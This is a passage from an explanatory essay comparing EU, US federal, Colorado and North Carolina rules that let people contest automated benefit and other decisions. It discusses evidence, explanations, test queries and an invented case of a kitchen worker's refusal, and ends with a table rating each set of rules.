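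The postponed sections also include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty as in force with a grace period. Until December 2027, a person may therefore have a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision, even though the Act does not yet require anyone to tell her that AI was involved.

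### US federal rules and Colorado's new law

No US federal statute gives people a general right to contest automated decisions. The nearest equivalent is a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 version required notice, a way to opt out, human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeal, human oversight and the agencies' inventories of their AI systems, but dropped notice and opt-out. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, still describes the 2024 requirements as current. Under the 2025 version, an agency can offer someone an appeal without telling her that AI contributed to the refusal.

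The memorandum binds agencies through their own chain of command, and a later administration can withdraw it. People normally can't sue to enforce it. The memorandum also doesn't bind the states, which administer unemployment insurance, food aid and Medicaid, so it would not have covered Michigan's fraud detection system.

Older law gives people more protection. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a welfare agency must give a person notice, reasons and a hearing with an impartial official before cutting off her benefits. Statutes for the main federal benefits generally give refused applicants a hearing too. A 1988 amendment to the Privacy Act covers agencies that match computer records to check who qualifies for a federal benefit. Before refusing or stopping a payment because of a match, the agency must normally verify the information, tell the person what it found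 and give her a chance to contest it. The amendment also covers state agencies that take part in these matching programmes, and it applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gaikwad and colleagues summarise it as giving consumers notice, correction and human review. They do not specify whether the reviewer must be able to overturn the decision. The state's attorney general enforces the law and individuals cannot sue under it, so someone whose request a company ignores depends on the attorney general to act.

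### An agency's duty and a person's right

Suppose the benefits agency has an internal rule that every refusal letter must mention the income program. If a clerk leaves the sentence out of the kitchen worker's letter, a manager can reprimand him, but the kitchen worker can do nothing about it. If a statute gave her a right to the notice, she could ask a tribunal to enforce it, and perhaps to excuse a late appeal. Gaikwad and colleagues call the internal rule an agency duty and the statutory right an affected-person right.

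They propose four questions for testing any rule or plan about AI:

- Which people does the system affect?
- Which harms does the government keep track of?
- Where can someone take a complaint?
- Who has the power to put a wrong decision right?

The first two questions concern what the government knows about its systems, and the other two concern what a person can do about them. An entry in a public register might list "rent applicants" and "wrong refusals" for the first two, but it would be no use to the kitchen worker unless it also listed an office that takes complaints and an official who can change the decision.

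Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 AI governance documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina, and interviewed nine members of that state's AI Leadership Council. They found that North Carolina had told its agencies to keep inventories, set up oversight teams and notify people whom their AI might affect. The document that calls for notice also disclaims any right that a person could enforce against the state. In the documents, they found no AI-specific right in force to challenge a state decision or have it corrected.

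A person refused public assistance in North Carolina can still appeal in the usual way, first at a county hearing, then at a state hearing, and then in court. She can see her case file, but if nobody has told her that a computer program was involved in the decision, she has little reason to ask how it worked.

The interviews help explain why the inventories came first. A governor can order agencies to list their systems, but only the legislature can let people sue, and two relevant bills have not moved since 2025. An existing office can also take on an inventory, while a complaint procedure needs staff and legal powers. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates."

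The state does have one AI-specific remedy in force. Since 2024, a person who appears in a fake sexual image made with AI has been able to sue for damages and to have the image destroyed. This remedy may exist because a faked image has an obvious victim and an offender who is not the state, but one example is too few to establish a pattern.

The study's evidence is strong for North Carolina but thin elsewhere, because each of the other 18 states contributed only one report. It also included no interviews with residents. The main risk it raises, that inventories and published plans might persuade people that the state has AI under control before anyone can challenge a decision, is still a hypothesis. The state's plan will help test it, since a public feedback mechanism is due this month and disclosure of AI in benefits decisions is due by March 2027. The concern will look justified if the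 feedback goes to someone who cannot act on it and the disclosure does not tell people how to appeal.

Gaikwad and colleagues also argue that protections in statutes last longer than those in executive policies. Federal agencies have had to list their AI uses since 2020, while the requirement to notify people lasted about a year. The argument is plausible, but people cannot use a statutory right until it takes effect. Colorado replaced its statute before it took effect, and the EU postponed part of its own.

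### An explanation and evidence of an error

An agency can explain a decision without giving the person evidence she could use to show that the reason is wrong. For example, it might tell a kitchen worker that it refused her because her monthly income is too high. The dated payroll entry, together with a letter from her employer listing the months she worked for that money, would give her evidence that the payment covered more than one month.

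Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had ended. People who obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs or the pattern of its results, succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%). Those who got none succeeded in one of 11. Among people with evidence, about 94% succeeded whether they had also received a detailed explanation or none. The four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost.

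These figures exaggerate the effect of evidence. Stewart searched regulators' published enforcement actions, which mostly report cases the regulators won. In doubtful cases, plaintiffs counted as having partial evidence if they could make a specific, testable claim, so well-prepared plaintiffs were more likely to fall into the group with evidence. One researcher did all the coding, and the tables don't quite agree (another count gives one success in 13). Stewart accepts that strong cases may both obtain evidence more easily and win more often. The study is best read as showing that people rarely win in court without evidence.

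Evidence is also not enough if the law gives a person no claim. By Stewart's count, the plaintiffs in six cases against online platforms had full evidence about the algorithms, and all six lost. Stewart attributes this to a US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. That law does not explain *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which the Supreme Court rejected because the plaintiffs had no valid claim that the company had aided terrorism. Similarly, a complete copy of her file would not have helped the Jordanian widow, because the programme's own rule did not count her foreign children.

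Freiesleben and colleagues use simple mathematics to show why common explanation tools provide weak evidence. Suppose a tool shows the kitchen worker that the program would have approved an otherwise identical applicant who earned one dollar more. The program is presumably wrong about one of them, because a poorer applicant should not do worse. But the explanation doesn't show which decision is wrong, so she can't use it to prove that her refusal was the mistake.

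They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead an agency to change a decision by its own standards.

The first is incorrect data. For example, the program might list the kitchen worker's monthly income as $8,000 when she earns $2,000 and the limit is $3,000. She can show the correct figure, and the program will then approve her under its own rule.

The second is relevant information that the program didn't use. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, for example, the student might have earlier drafts with dates on them. People have to be able to submit such evidence, and a person has to judge it, because the program has no input for it.

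The third kind applies only to models that learn from data. A developer who trains 100 equally accurate models, changing only arbitrary settings, may find that 70 refuse an applicant and 30 approve her. If the data justify approving her, 70 models are wrong, and if they justify refusing her, 30 are. A model drawn at random from the group therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her:

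chance of error ≥ the smaller of the share that refuse and the share that approve

This gives a reviewer a good reason to look at her case, but not to approve it automatically, since most of the models refused her. For a fixed rule like the one about back pay, all 100 copies would give the same wrong answer.

### Records, comparison cases and test queries

Three proposals from 2026 would give people evidence without a lawsuit. The simplest is to show a person the data about her that the program used. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its record of her debts is wrong. An explanation of the refusal might happen to reveal the mistake, but asking her to check the record would be easier and more reliable.

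A second proposal would let an applicant compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart gives the example of a US company whose hiring software rejected older applicants, which a regulator could show only by looking at results across many people. An individual complainant can't easily make that comparison, because other applicants' files contain private information. An agency could instead publish totals, such as how many applicants had a lump sum in their pay record and how many of those it refused.

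The most ambitious proposal is a test query, in which a person changes one fact in her application and sees whether the result changes. In Stewart's invented example, a screening program gives a 58-year-old job applicant a score of 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Applicants could ask for access within 30 days of a refusal and run up to 50 queries on the version of the program that assessed them.

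Huang and Grote also want the person to choose the queries, because an organisation could otherwise pick examples that make it look fair. They would give her a case worker to help, since she may not know which facts matter. She would have to test combinations as well as single facts, because a program might treat white applicants and men normally but favour white men. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

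Critics object to the cost of letting people contest decisions. Stewart answers with US credit reports, which people have long been able to dispute. About 4% of consumers do so each year, making roughly 8 million disputes at $5 to $10 each, or $40 million to $80 million. But $5 or $10 might pay for an automatic check and would not pay for a reviewer to spend 45 minutes on the case. Agencies would also have to keep old versions of their software, and training dozens of extra models to measure disagreement would add to the cost. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to let people contest its decisions, it may be questionable whether it should automate them. That argument is a good one when the decisions concern public benefits, though an agency might respond by cutting the benefit to pay for the checks.

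Secrecy is a stronger objection for companies than for governments. With enough queries, an outsider could copy a lender's model or infer private information about other people, so both Stewart and Huang and Grote limit the number of queries. A benefits agency has less to protect, since its program should be applying published rules. If a supplier claims the software is a trade secret, the agency could follow the approach in *Dun & Bradstreet* and show the information to a regulator or court.

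The third objection is that people will learn how to cheat. Stewart argues that 50 queries are too few to discover a program's cut-off, which may be true of a model with hundreds of inputs but not of a simple rule. If the cut-off is a single income between zero and $4,096, each query can halve the range, so ten queries will find it to within $4. In a benefits system this hardly matters, because the income limit is normally public and the person still has to prove her income. It matters more for a fraud detector, where Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. Huang and Grote add that people who are already better off may be better at exploiting what they learn.

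An organisation could also cheat by making its program behave fairly during tests and differently on real applications, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart's remedy is surprise audits and penalties.

None of the three papers tests its proposals with real complainants. For someone refused a benefit, her own records are the best place to start, since they are easy to provide and reveal little that the agency could reasonably keep secret. Test queries are more useful for finding bias in models that learn from data.

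### One refusal under EU and US federal rules

Suppose the kitchen worker lives in an EU country, where a national benefits agency has refused her claim because its program read her back pay as monthly income. Her American counterpart has the same problem with a federal agency. (In reality, local authorities hand out much of the rent help in the United States, and the federal memorandum would not bind them.)

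If the refusal was fully automated, the GDPR requires the EU agency to tell the worker that it makes decisions this way. It can do so in the privacy notice she received when she applied, so the refusal letter may not mention it. The American gets a letter with a reason, but the agency doesn't have to mention AI. If it found the income by matching her records against another agency's, the Privacy Act should give her notice of the finding and time to dispute it before the refusal becomes final.

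The European's deadline comes from national law. In Germany, for example, she would normally have one month to object. She can also ask for a copy of her data, but the agency has a month to reply and can sometimes take two more. Even if she asks on the third day, she could miss her deadline by waiting for the reply, so she should object first and add her reasons later. The American's deadline depends on the programme. The Social Security Administration, for example, allows 60 days. She can usually inspect her case file before the hearing. Neither woman has a right under these rules to a free advocate, though the European can ask a non-profit organisation to take a data protection complaint to the regulator for her.

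The rules on automated decisions add little at the registration stage. Neither the GDPR nor the memorandum requires the signed receipt that paralegals near Chennai insisted on. If the European complains to the data protection regulator and hears nothing for three months, she can take the regulator to court.

The European applicant can go to a reviewer at the agency who, under the official guidance, should be able to change the decision. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, the applicant can normally appeal to a court. The data protection regulator can order the agency to respect her rights but would not usually decide whether she qualifies for rent help. The American applicant can get a hearing before an official who can reverse the refusal. The memorandum's human review could help her sooner if the reviewer has the same power and enough time to use it.

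The GDPR gives the European claimant a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but her payroll record is accurate and the program misread it. She needs the reviewer or the court to apply the rule on back pay themselves, and the American claimant needs the hearing officer to do the same. Both have a good case if they bring the employer's letter, but either could lose without it.

After the European wins, the data protection regulator could order the agency to change how it processes everyone's pay data, or to stop. Someone would have to persuade the regulator to investigate, and it might consider a misread benefits rule outside its remit. The American's victory normally settles only her own claim. The memorandum requires the agency to monitor its own system, but she can't force it to act on what it finds. If she wants the program changed for everyone, she will probably need a lawsuit on behalf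 of a group.

### The rules and the five features

The table judges what each set of rules gives a person like the kitchen worker, leaving aside how well agencies follow it.

| | Access | Help | Power | Independence | Correction of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Good: she can see her data and learn how the agency used them | A non-profit may complain for her | The reviewer should be able to change the decision | The reviewer works for the agency; the regulator and courts do not | The regulator can order a change or a halt |
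| EU AI Act, Articles 85 and 86 | An explanation if she asks; notice from December 2027 | Any organisation may complain | None over her own case | The regulator is separate from the agency in most cases | The regulator can act if the system breaks the Act |
| US federal memorandum | An appeal, but no notice of AI | None | Human review and appeal | Depends on the programme | The agency monitors itself |
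| US benefit hearings | Reasons and a hearing | She may bring a lawyer, usually at her own cost | The hearing officer can reverse the refusal | The officer should have had no part in the refusal | Usually none beyond her case |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notice | None | Human review | Only the attorney general can enforce it | Only through the attorney general |

For an individual refusal, the GDPR combined with a national court appeal helps her most. A US benefit hearing helps almost as much, without any reference to AI. The AI Act's two rights add little for her, but Article 85 could be useful to an organisation that has collected many similar complaints.

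All five sets of rules are weakest on helping people appeal. They let a person bring an advocate or let an organisation complain, but none funds someone to read the refusal letter with her and follow up with the agency. Legislators could fund paralegals to do this from the automated system's budget. They could also require agencies to attach the records behind a refusal to the letter, so that people would not have to spend a month of their appeal period requesting them.

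The table can't show how many people use these rights or how many win. Data protection regulators could ask benefits agencies for the numbers of automated refusals, requests for human review, reversals and resulting payments.
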